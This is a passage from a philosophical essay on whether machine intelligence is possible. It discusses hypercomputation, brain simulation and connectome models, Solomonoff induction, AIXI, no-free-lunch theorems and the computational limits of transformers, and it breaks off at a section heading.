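Some critics dismiss hypercomputers too quickly. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) observes that nobody has shown any proposed design to be physically possible, and gives the Church-Turing thesis as the reason. This argument is circular if it relies on the physical version of the thesis, which says that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine. Turing's own thesis is about what a human clerk can compute by following rules, so it doesn't settle what physics allows.

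### Did the original thesis rule out hypercomputers?

Copeland argues that Church and Turing's thesis was only about what a human clerk can compute, and that many philosophers wrongly credit Turing with proving that Turing machines can compute whatever any machine can.

Müller disagrees about the history and concludes from Turing's own writing that the thesis was about machines as well as people. Turing wrote in 1936 that a number is computable if a machine can write down its decimal, and in 1947 he described a "rule of thumb" process and a "machine process" as the same thing.

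These remarks suggest that Turing had machines in mind, but probably machines that follow definite rules one step at a time. Copeland's main point holds on either reading, because Turing's argument about the clerk provides no evidence about black holes or continuous quantities.

### Interactive computing

The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin argued that interactive computing, which familiar machines already do, is more expressive than Turing machines. A standard Turing machine receives its whole input at the start, works alone, and stops when it has an answer. An operating system, by contrast, runs indefinitely and responds to events that nobody could have listed in advance. Similarly, a chess program's next input depends on how its opponent responds to its last move.

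Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind ...*, defend a more careful version. They list seven features that the standard model leaves out: interaction, processes that run at the same time, processes that never end, real time, richer input, true randomness, and programs that examine their own workings. They accept that none makes a new function computable. In their view, these features increase expressive power, the range of processes a formalism can represent. They compare Turing machines to bricks. Even if all bricks are equivalent for building purposes, it doesn't follow that all houses are equivalent.

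Interaction adds no new functions. In a chess game, for example, the program has received a finite list of moves at each point, and choosing a reply to that list is an ordinary computation. A Turing machine given the list so far can choose the same reply, and can do so again after the next move. If the opponent knew the answers to halting questions, the program could pass them on, but the uncomputable part would have come from the opponent, as in Davis's complaint about inputs.

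A machine that tosses a fair coin forever will almost certainly produce an uncomputable sequence, but we can't choose which one, so we can't use it to determine whether programs halt.

Petters and Jung are right that a theory of the mind should not treat thinking as a single calculation with a fixed input. That is a good reason to state the narrow premise in terms of how people respond to everything that has happened to them so far. Their point is not an objection to machine intelligence, because ordinary computers already interact with the world.

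### What a hypercomputer would change

A hypercomputer that solved the halting problem could tell us whether Antihydra halts. It could also decide, for any polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution, by checking whether a search for one would ever stop. But the broad premise would still be false, because it is about what Turing machines can compute. Restating it in terms of hypercomputers would not make it true either. Turing's proof also applies to machines with an oracle, so no machine with a halting oracle can decide, in every case, whether machines with that oracle halt.

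The narrow premise could be true even if hypercomputers existed. If one worked near a black hole, for example, ordinary computers might still do everything that people do. The premise would be in doubt only if human intelligence depended on a process that no Turing machine could reproduce. Copeland thinks the brain might use such a process. Davis, in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, says there is every reason to believe that brains execute algorithms. He says nobody knows whether they do anything else, but he finds it simpler to suppose that they don't. The proposals for hypercomputers give little reason to think that they do, since brains are noisy and work for only a finite time.

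If brains turned out to be hypercomputers, an ordinary computer might be unable to match them, whatever its program. The argument from Turing machines would then fail, but machines could still be intelligent if engineers learned to build the brain's process into them.

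## Simulating a human brain

If an ordinary computer can simulate a brain, the narrow premise is true. The argument has four steps:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and intelligent behaviour depends on how it turns signals from the senses into signals to the muscles.
2. A computer can simulate this system closely enough to respond as a brain would.
3. A computer that responds as a brain would, with equipment to supply its inputs and carry out its outputs, can do what people do when they act intelligently.
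4. Therefore whatever people do when they act intelligently is computable.

The argument doesn't need the broad premise. A simulated brain would be no better than a real one at deciding whether programs halt.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical. Few scientists dispute step 1, since drugs, injuries and electrical stimulation of the brain all change how people think and act. Step 2 is less certain, because it depends on the laws of physics and on how closely a simulation has to follow the brain. Step 3 relies on the fact that the brain contributes to behaviour by sending signals, which a computer can also do. It would not be true of the stomach, because digestion has to change real food and a simulated stomach cannot. Whether the computer would understand anything is a separate question.

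### The Church-Turing fallacy

Many writers have tried to derive step 2 from the Church-Turing thesis, which would make studying the brain unnecessary. Copeland calls this the Church-Turing fallacy. The thesis covers only rule-following that requires no insight, and it gives no reason to believe that all thinking is like that.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made this mistake in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They wrote that Turing's results entail that a standard computer, given the right program and enough time and memory, can display any systematic pattern of responses to its environment. Turing did not prove this. A device that correctly answered every halting question would respond systematically, but no Turing machine can answer them all correctly.

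Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines more careful arguments that the brain computes. One relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis. The modest version of the thesis is about systems that compute, so we can apply it to the brain only if we already know that the brain computes. The bold version, about all physical systems, would be false if any process were truly random. Even if it were true, it would apply to stomachs as much as to brains, so it couldn't explain what is special about minds.

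This last complaint matters for computationalism, the view that computations in the brain explain our mental capacities. The simulation argument does not require computationalism. Computers simulate storms, although few people think storms compute, and step 2 could be true even if brains did not compute either.

Judson Webb argued in 1980 that human behaviour is computable because people have only finitely many internal states and can tell apart only finitely many states of their environment. Turing had assumed the same about the clerk, but his reason was that finite written instructions must be able to replace the clerk's states of mind. As Piccinini points out, this reason doesn't apply to people who are not calculating, and neuroscientists usually describe neurons with quantities that vary continuously. Turing wrote in 1948 that "discipline is certainly not enough in itself to produce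 intelligence", and he thought that a machine would also need initiative.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a theory of the mind must eventually explain intelligence in terms of parts that have none, and that the Church-Turing thesis must cover whatever those parts do. Piccinini agrees that the parts should not be intelligent, but denies that they have to follow procedures. The parts of a stomach, for example, have no intelligence and don't follow a program.

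The fallacy appeared in print under Piccinini's own name. His entry on artificial intelligence in a 2006 encyclopedia treated the truth of Turing's thesis as enough to show that computers can reproduce mental processes. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini explains that in the version he submitted, this conclusion also depended on McCulloch and Pitts's theory that mental processes are computations. That condition disappeared after he submitted the entry, and he never saw proofs. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow from the Church-Turing thesis.

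### How exact a simulation has to be

One apparent obstacle to step 2 is that the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, while a digital computer stores each number to a finite number of digits. The resulting errors may grow. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so a computer can predict the system's behavior only a short time ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a simulated brain double every tenth of a second. An error of one part in a billion would become as large as the quantity itself in about three seconds. Making the simulation a thousand times more precise would extend this by only about one second.

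A computer probably couldn't predict everything a particular person will do tomorrow, but a simulation of a brain doesn't have to. It only has to behave as a brain might. Neurons are noisy, partly because the random motion of molecules affects whether and when they fire. This noise would soon make two identical brains in identical surroundings behave differently, yet neither would be less intelligent than the other. Similarly, someone who gives the same directions on two mornings may word them differently, and both answers can be right.

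Noise also limits how much precision could matter, because a brain can't reliably use a difference that its own noise hides. Averaging helps somewhat, since the average of N independent noisy signals has √N times less noise than a single signal. Averaging all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would reduce the noise by a factor of about 300,000, so a simulation would need fewer than six extra decimal digits. Averaging a thousand readings a second over an 80-year life would add just over six more. This estimate assumes that the noise in a single signal never falls below some fixed level. Copeland has questioned that assumption for physical systems in general, but nobody has shown that neurons violate it.

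No program can predict truly random noise, but a simulation can use random numbers from a physical source or from a formula whose output looks random. Turing made a similar point in 1950 about analogue machines, which work with continuous quantities and give slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could imitate such a machine's answer for the value of pi by choosing at random among several numbers close to 3.14. If the brain is random, the narrow premise should therefore be about what people might do and how likely each action is.

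Piccinini warns that if any approximation counts, however poor, the claim that computers can approximate every physical system is trivial. The narrow premise requires an approximation good enough to preserve intelligence. A simulated brain would have to solve the problems a person could solve and learn as readily as a person does.

### Penrose's quantum proposal

Finite precision would not be enough if neurons used a process that no Turing machine could approximate. Penrose proposed such a process because he believed Gödel's theorem required one. In quantum theory, a system can be in a combination of several states, and measuring it seems to leave it in just one. Physicists call this change the collapse of the wave function. Penrose regards it as a physical process that present theories do not explain, and suggests that it is uncomputable and helps to produce consciousness. As *Consciousness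 in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) recounts, Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these quantum processes take place in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a neuron's internal skeleton.

According to *Bayes or Heisenberg* (2025), Penrose and Hameroff proposed a single quantum state that extends through connected neurons across the cortex. Interactions with surrounding molecules would destroy such a state, and the physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that in a brain this would happen far too fast for any useful quantum computation. Hameroff and colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated that the state would last much longer.

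Researchers are still studying quantum effects in microtubules. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026), for example, is about tryptophan, one of the amino acids in these tubes. Long-lasting quantum states might make a brain much harder to simulate, but ordinary quantum effects would not make it uncomputable, because quantum computers compute only functions that Turing machines can compute. Penrose's argument also requires the collapse of quantum states to follow an uncomputable law, and nobody has found evidence that it does. His main reason for expecting such a law was the argument from Gödel's theorem, which doesn't show that mathematicians do anything uncomputable.

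### What researchers have simulated so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from emulation, which must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The argument from physics is about emulation in this sense, because it starts from the laws that govern the brain's parts.

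Computers have run models of several nervous systems. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a worm model that controls a simulated body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) presents a similar model of a fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) model the fly's nerve cord as well as its brain. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of a mouse's cortex (the outer layer of the brain) run on a Japanese supercomputer in 2025. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulate a network as large as a human brain.

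| Model | Simulated neurons | Part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 136 | Part of a nervous system of 302 neurons |
| Fly (Eon Systems) | About 140,000 | Central brain |
| Fly (Minnick and colleagues) | 172,433 | Brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse (Allen Institute) | About 9 million | Cortex |
| Human-sized network (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion | Whole brain |

Minnick and colleagues started from a connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses that connect them, which other researchers had made from one female fly. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule. Its voltage v drifts towards −52 millivolts, while input g from other neurons pushes it up or down. With time in milliseconds, the rule is

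20 × dv/dt = −52 − v + g

When v rises above −45, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and does not respond to its inputs for 2.2 milliseconds. After a short delay, each synapse from the firing neuron raises or lowers the receiving neuron's g by 0.275 millivolts, depending on the type of neuron. This change fades over the next few milliseconds.

The team took these numbers from an earlier model and did not adjust them. Even so, the simulated fly reached 95% of the 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls. When the team shuffled the connections but kept the number and type for each neuron, the fly reached 18%. It reached 2% when they disconnected its senses and replayed recorded leg commands from a different starting direction. Success therefore depended on both the real wiring and feedback from the senses.

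However, the network controlled only part of the simulated fly's behaviour. A hand-written rule chose the direction of each turn from the difference in smell between left and right, while the network determined how strongly the odour attracted or repelled the fly. The body model supplied the walking movements. The network also lacks electrical synapses and the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which are important for memory, but in the model it activated 68%. The simulated fly could learn to avoid an odour when the team paired it with a punishment signal, but it also learned to avoid the odour when the signal came alone, until the team reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

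Eon's fly uses body controllers trained to imitate how real flies move, and the company acknowledges that simulated vision currently has little effect on the fly's behaviour. *The digital sphinx* connected a model of a worm's wiring to a fly's body, and after training, the body walked like a fly's. Because training can produce lifelike movement even with another animal's wiring, such movement is weak evidence that a model works as the animal's brain does.

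The mouse model represents each neuron in more detail, as a branching structure with many compartments, and simulates the cortex at rest. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told the news site GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

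The human-sized network has 100 trillion synapses and ran on 11.2 million processor cores. But Feng and colleagues derived its connections from MRI scans, which do not show individual synapses, so it is not a copy of anyone's brain.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle for small brains. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly model with about 166,700 neurons that runs on a single chip. Data are harder to get. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports that the largest brain map so far, which appeared in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Without such recordings, it is hard to work out how each neuron behaves or to check whether a model is right.

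The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, but notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

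### Landgrebe and Smith's objections

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept that the mind is physical but argue that mathematics cannot adequately model complex systems such as people. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they reply to a version of the simulation argument that relies on Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

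Landgrebe and Smith object that this principle is only a conjecture, and that modern physics' models of nature are very incomplete and mostly apply to artificial or idealised situations. Nobody has proved the principle, but step 2 requires only an approximate simulation of one kind of system. Their objection would be stronger if they could identify something in neurons that a computer cannot approximate, as Penrose tried to do.

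Landgrebe and Smith's objection about data is more serious. A simulation needs equations for the brain and a starting state, and they argue that nobody can obtain either. They estimate that a brain contains about 10^26 interacting particles, which also exchange energy and information with the environment.

Measuring all those particles does seem hopeless, but a simulation may not need to represent them individually. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses, or one for every trillion particles. If it's enough to model neurons and synapses, the task is vastly smaller, though still enormous. The fly experiments give this idea some support, since very simple simulated neurons with realistic wiring reproduced some of the animal's behaviour. The experiments' failures suggest that wiring alone is not enough, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which other details matter. The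 simulation could also start from any state that a healthy brain could be in, rather than a particular person's, although somebody would still have to find such a state.

Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew the equations and the starting state. This concession is enough for the narrow premise, because a suitable program can exist even if nobody can find it. Their objection is therefore a reason to doubt that engineers will build an intelligent machine by copying a brain, but it doesn't show that no machine could do what a brain does, and it doesn't apply to other ways of building one.

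Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history, and would not predict an open environment, where the future may not resemble the past. This would be a good objection to a recording of a brain, but a simulation can calculate a response to any input, including input the original brain never received. It would not have to predict its environment any better than a person does. Landgrebe and Smith describe intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. If this ability comes from physical processes in the brain, as their materialism implies, an accurate simulation of those processes would respond adequately too.

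## One system that could learn any computable task

An accurate simulation of a brain would be a single program that can learn many different tasks. The universal machine in Step 1 of the argument from Turing machines can run any program. If every interesting problem is computable, this machine could solve each one, provided it is given a suitable program.

The broad premise is that for every interesting problem there is a program that solves it. It doesn't follow that one program solves them all, which is a much stronger claim, just as every lock can have a key without any key opening every lock. As Müller (2023) explains in *Philosophy of AI*, what a universal machine does depends on its further input. If that input contains only a list of sums with their answers, somebody still has to work out the rules for addition. People need intelligence largely for finding methods, so an argument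 that leaves this to the programmer omits much of the problem.

### Searching through all programs

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a program that finds other programs. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. For example, finding two factors of a 200-digit number may take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying.

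The search proceeds in rounds. In round k, it runs every program of up to k bits from the beginning, gives a program of l bits 2^(k − l) steps, and tests whatever the program prints. In round 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets 4. Each program's step limit doubles in the next round.

To keep the rounds short, Levin's search uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, as with the four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. Each program corresponds to an interval containing the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. The interval for an l-bit program has length 2^−l. For the four strings, the lengths are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The intervals never overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. This result is called Kraft's inequality, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves it. Because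 of this bound, round k takes at most 2^k steps.

If an l-bit program solves the problem in t steps, the search finds a solution in fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps, not counting the time spent on tests and on switching between programs. The factor 2^l is the same for every instance, so as instances grow, the search is slower than even the fastest program by no more than a fixed factor. Nobody has to know which program is fastest.

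The fixed factor is usually enormous. For a 20-bit program that needs a thousand steps, the limit is about four billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. For a 100-bit program, about the length of a dozen typed characters, that also needs a thousand steps, the limit is 5 × 10^33 steps, which would take a machine doing 10^18 steps a second 160 million years.

### Predicting any computable sequence

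Levin's search also needs a test, and for many tasks no test can be run in time. Nobody can test a forecast of tomorrow's weather until tomorrow, for example. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for such cases. It predicts how any sequence of data will continue.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, connect Solomonoff's method with two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham preferred the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps every program whose output fits the data so far, but gives shorter programs more weight. An l-bit program has a weight of 2^−l, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin l times. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the weight of the programs that print the data followed by a 1, divided by the weight of all the programs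 that print the data.

Suppose there were only three programs:

| Program's output | Length in bits | Weight | Share at the start | Share after 01 | Share after 01010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000... | 3 | 1/8 | 78% | 0 | 0 |
| 01010101... | 5 | 1/32 | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| 01011111... | 8 | 1/256 | 2% | 11% | 0 |

All three programs output 0 first. The method then gives 0 a probability of 78% for the second symbol, but the symbol is 1. This rules out the first program and leaves the other two with weights in the ratio 8 to 1. Those two agree until the fifth symbol, where the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9, and the symbol is 0.

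Intelligence tests reward the same preference for simple rules. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected next number is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

Suppose that some program of L bits generates the sequence, and that we always predict the symbol with the greater weight behind it. With all programs included, we make at most L errors, however long the sequence is. Each error eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight, so the total weight, which starts at no more than 1, at least halves each time. It never falls below 2^−L, because the program that generates the sequence never fails and so keeps that weight.

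If the data involve chance, even someone who knows the exact probabilities will make errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite a theorem that the expected number of extra errors Solomonoff's method makes grows no faster than the square root of the number that person makes.

### Why no program can make these predictions

Suppose a program made Solomonoff's predictions. We could write a second program that runs the first at every step and prints the opposite symbol, so every prediction would be wrong. But if the second program is L bits long, Solomonoff's method makes at most L errors on the sequence it prints. The (L + 1)th error would contradict this limit, so no program makes Solomonoff's predictions.

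The same trick works against any program that always makes a prediction, because for each one there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Putnam used an argument of this kind in the 1960s against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce inductive reasoning to rules. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, recounts that Putnam took Carnap to be aiming at a "universal learning machine". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that a more general version of Putnam's argument also defeats Solomonoff's method, which had seemed to revive that aim.

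We can approximate the prediction, but we can't tell when an answer is final, as with the machines that revise their answers to halting questions. As Leike and Hutter explain, we can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to the total once it has printed the data. The total rises towards the right value. But a short program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print the data later, and its large weight could then reverse the prediction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the estimated probabilities eventually converge but may get worse first.

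Giving less weight to slow programs can yield a computable method. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes one such weighting, the Speed Prior, which assigns a total probability of about 1/n to all data that take more than about n steps to compute. Because the resulting predictor is itself a program, it fails to predict some computable sequence.

### AIXI

In 2000 Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that acts as well as predicts. On each turn it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. AIXI gives a weight to every program that could be the environment, as Solomonoff did. For each possible action, it considers every observation that might follow, its own best reply to each, and so on into the future. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

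Legg and Hutter illustrate this type of task with a game in which the player guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one head wins only 18% of the time and guessing two wins 81%. AIXI would start with some weight on both fair and biased coins and change its guess as the evidence for a bias grew.

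AIXI is uncomputable too, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, a computable environment could run that program, give no reward as long as the agent did what the program predicted, and give the maximum reward on every turn after the agent did anything else. In this environment, AIXI would come to expect almost no reward from continuing to follow the program. It would also keep some fixed weight on the true environment, which always predicts the rewards correctly, so it would expect more reward from doing something else. AIXI would therefore deviate from the program that computes its actions, which is a contradiction.

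Leike and Hutter also show that no program can compute AIXI, as Hutter defined it, even as the limit of improving guesses. One reason is that two actions may be equally good, and confirming a tie is harder than finding the better of two unequal actions. A program can approach the right choice in the limit if we accept actions slightly worse than the best and change how AIXI values environments that may end. Nobody could use this agent, though, because it has to act at some point, and there is never a point at which the program can confirm that its current choice is good enough. For some choices of universal machine, an agent that always came within one-ninth of the best possible score would have to solve the halting problem.

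Researchers have built rough approximations of AIXI that learn simple games, such as a version of Pac-Man. But even with unlimited computing power, AIXI does not always end up acting as well as possible, because it may explore too little. If its initial weights strongly favour the false hypothesis that leaving a room ends all future reward, it will stay in the room and never discover the error. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that explores more and whose average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks to zero. A program can also approach this agent's choices in the limit.

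### Measuring intelligence across all environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

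IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a low score, since chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A simple program that records which actions have worked should do better, because it can exploit basic regularities in many environments. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would do, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

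Since K is uncomputable, nobody can calculate the score exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A more basic problem is that K depends on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to determine whether an agent scores high or low. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, a very short program could describe chess, so Deep Blue would get a high score.

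The ideal learner is therefore not a machine, and no human is an ideal learner either. Modern encryption software can turn a secret key into a long string of digits. The program and key may take only a few thousand bits, so Solomonoff's method would make at most a few thousand errors before predicting every digit correctly. Without the key, a person can do no better than guess, even after seeing billions of digits. If the narrow premise is true, Putnam's argument also applies to people, so for each person there is a computable sequence that they would always predict wrongly. (If their guesses are partly random, the sequence can always continue with the symbol they are less likely to guess.) Step 4 of the argument for machine intelligence therefore can't require the ability to learn everything computable, because then no human would count as intelligent.

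### No free lunch

Another theorem seems to rule out general learning. In 1996 David Wolpert proved one of the results now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. If all functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of possible answers are counted equally, every learning method has the same average accuracy on inputs it has not yet seen. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about searching for the best of many options.

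For example, suppose a yes-or-no question has an answer for each of eight objects, and a learner has seen five of the answers, all "yes". There are eight ways to fill in the other three, which the theorem weights equally. Averaged over those eight, any set of predictions gets 1.5 of the three right, so predicting "no" works as well as predicting "yes".

The result depends on counting the functions equally, which amounts to assuming that a coin toss decided each answer. Past answers then carry no information about new ones, so nobody can learn from them. Almost all the functions in this average have no pattern. Among functions with a million yes-or-no answers, fewer than two in 10^30 have a program at least 100 bits shorter than the plain list of answers.

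Solomonoff's method drops this assumption by giving more weight to functions with short programs, so it does not contradict the theorem. The theorem does show that a learner must favour some functions over others, and that whatever it gains on regular problems it loses on irregular ones. This loss matters little if the problems people care about are mostly regular, an empirical claim that the theorem does not contradict.

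### Hassabis and LeCun

These issues came up in a public dispute in December 2025, described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, at which computers easily beat people, who have too little memory to search through many possible moves.

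Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he argued that, given enough time, memory and data, the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable. He called brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data, like those behind chatbots) "approximate Turing Machines". The next month, Fortune (2026) reported his view that the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

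LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines but think it would make little difference if they were. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, and feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

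The fraction is certainly tiny. There are about 10^301 possible pictures made of a thousand black or white squares, so a complete list of answers to a yes-or-no question about them has that many entries. A brain with 10^14 synapses could not store such a list even if each synapse held a thousand bits. But nearly all of these lists are patternless, and nobody would want to learn them. Counting functions is therefore a weak argument against general intelligence, just as it is against the broad premise.

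Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each would approach zero. This assumes that each task needs its own share. The same rules for addition work for infinitely many sums, and a method that works for many tasks could likewise avoid needing separate energy for each. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure and do harm when they conflict. How general a system can be in practice therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common. Their proposal to judge AI by how fast it acquires useful new skills is compatible with considerable generality.

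Hassabis's claim about learning is too strong if we take it literally. Although every computable sequence has some learner that can master it, no computable learner can master them all. For any computable learner, some computable sequence makes every one of its predictions wrong, so more data can't help. More computing time helps only up to a point. For any computable limit on running time, some learner eventually predicts every sequence that a program can generate within that limit, but it still fails on a sequence that takes longer to compute.

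A teacher could avoid this problem by telling the learner which program generates the sequence. An approximate Turing machine could then follow the program, and Hassabis's comparison may support no more than that. He could also concede that any particular learner will fail on some sequences, since these are hardly natural tasks, and still maintain that brains are extremely general. But then the evidence for their generality has to come from what people actually learn, such as chess and aircraft design, and the comparison with Turing machines adds little.

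### What transformers can compute and learn

Most foundation models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads a text and produces the next token (a word or part of a word). The text passes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. A longer text therefore increases the amount of parallel computation but not the number of sequential steps.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that this limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass, if it stores its internal numbers with realistic precision. Given five cups in a row and a long list of instructions, each to swap two cups, a person can find the final order by following the swaps one at a time. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of this type can find the final order in a single pass for lists of every length.

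The limit disappears if the model can write down intermediate steps. It can write the order of the cups after each swap, read it back, and continue, using the text much as a Turing machine uses its tape. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that when the number of steps is limited to some fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines can solve under the same kind of limit. Jorge Pérez and colleagues had shown in 2019 that with unlimited steps and unlimited precision, transformers can compute whatever Turing machines can.

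Existing models can do this too, if there is no limit on how much text they may produce. In 2024 Dale Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini wrote a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply 2,027 rules for rewriting strings of symbols. These rules simulate a universal Turing machine, and the researchers checked that the model applied every one correctly. Hassabis was therefore right to call foundation models approximate Turing machines.

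But the researchers supplied the rules, as a programmer supplies a universal machine with its program. This sort of universality is also very easy to achieve. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods described a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols, and it learns nothing unless somebody gives it a program for learning.

A system may also be able to represent a rule that its training never finds. Suppose there are 100 switches and a lamp that is on exactly when an odd number of ten particular switches are on. A transformer can represent this rule, and a little over 100 random examples are nearly always enough to identify the ten switches by solving simultaneous equations. But neural networks are usually trained by making many small adjustments that each reduce their errors slightly, and this works badly here. A guess that includes only nine of the ten switches predicts the lamp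 no better than chance, so almost nothing shows that it is close.

Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that training a simple transformer on problems of this kind takes a great many adjustments if the training examples include only the final answers. If they also include intermediate results, such as whether an odd number of the first two relevant switches are on, a single adjustment can be enough.

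## Learning to act like a person with limited time and data

A computable task can still be beyond any real computer, either because every program for it is too slow or because nobody can find the right one. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published a theorem that establishes something weaker than they claimed. They argued that it shows nobody can feasibly build a human-like machine by training it on human behaviour.

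### Perfect play in chess

A program can work out perfect play in chess by reasoning backwards from the end of the game. It first marks as lost every position in which the player to move is in checkmate. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if there are legal moves but all of them lead to positions won for the opponent. It repeats this step until it can mark no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws.

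The procedure must finish, because chess has finitely many positions. But the computer scientist John Tromp has estimated that nearly 5 × 10^44 positions are legal. A computer that examined 10^18 positions a second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to examine them all.

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the instance, so it is of little use for analysing chess on a board of fixed size. It is more useful for chess on an n × n board, with more pieces as n grows. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to decide who wins from a given position grows exponentially with n, provided no rule ends long games early.

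Their result depends on an argument similar to the halting proof. A program can take another program's text, n symbols long, run that program on its own text for 2^n steps, and print the opposite of its answer. No much faster program can give all the same answers, because the two would disagree when given the faster program's text. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed that chess positions on large boards can simulate computations of exponential length, so no program for chess on these boards can be fast either.

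Computers can beat people at chess without solving the game, because people don't play perfectly either. Similarly, the ideal way to learn is uncomputable, but people fall far short of it, so a computer doesn't need to reach it to learn better than they do.

### Fast checking and slow searching

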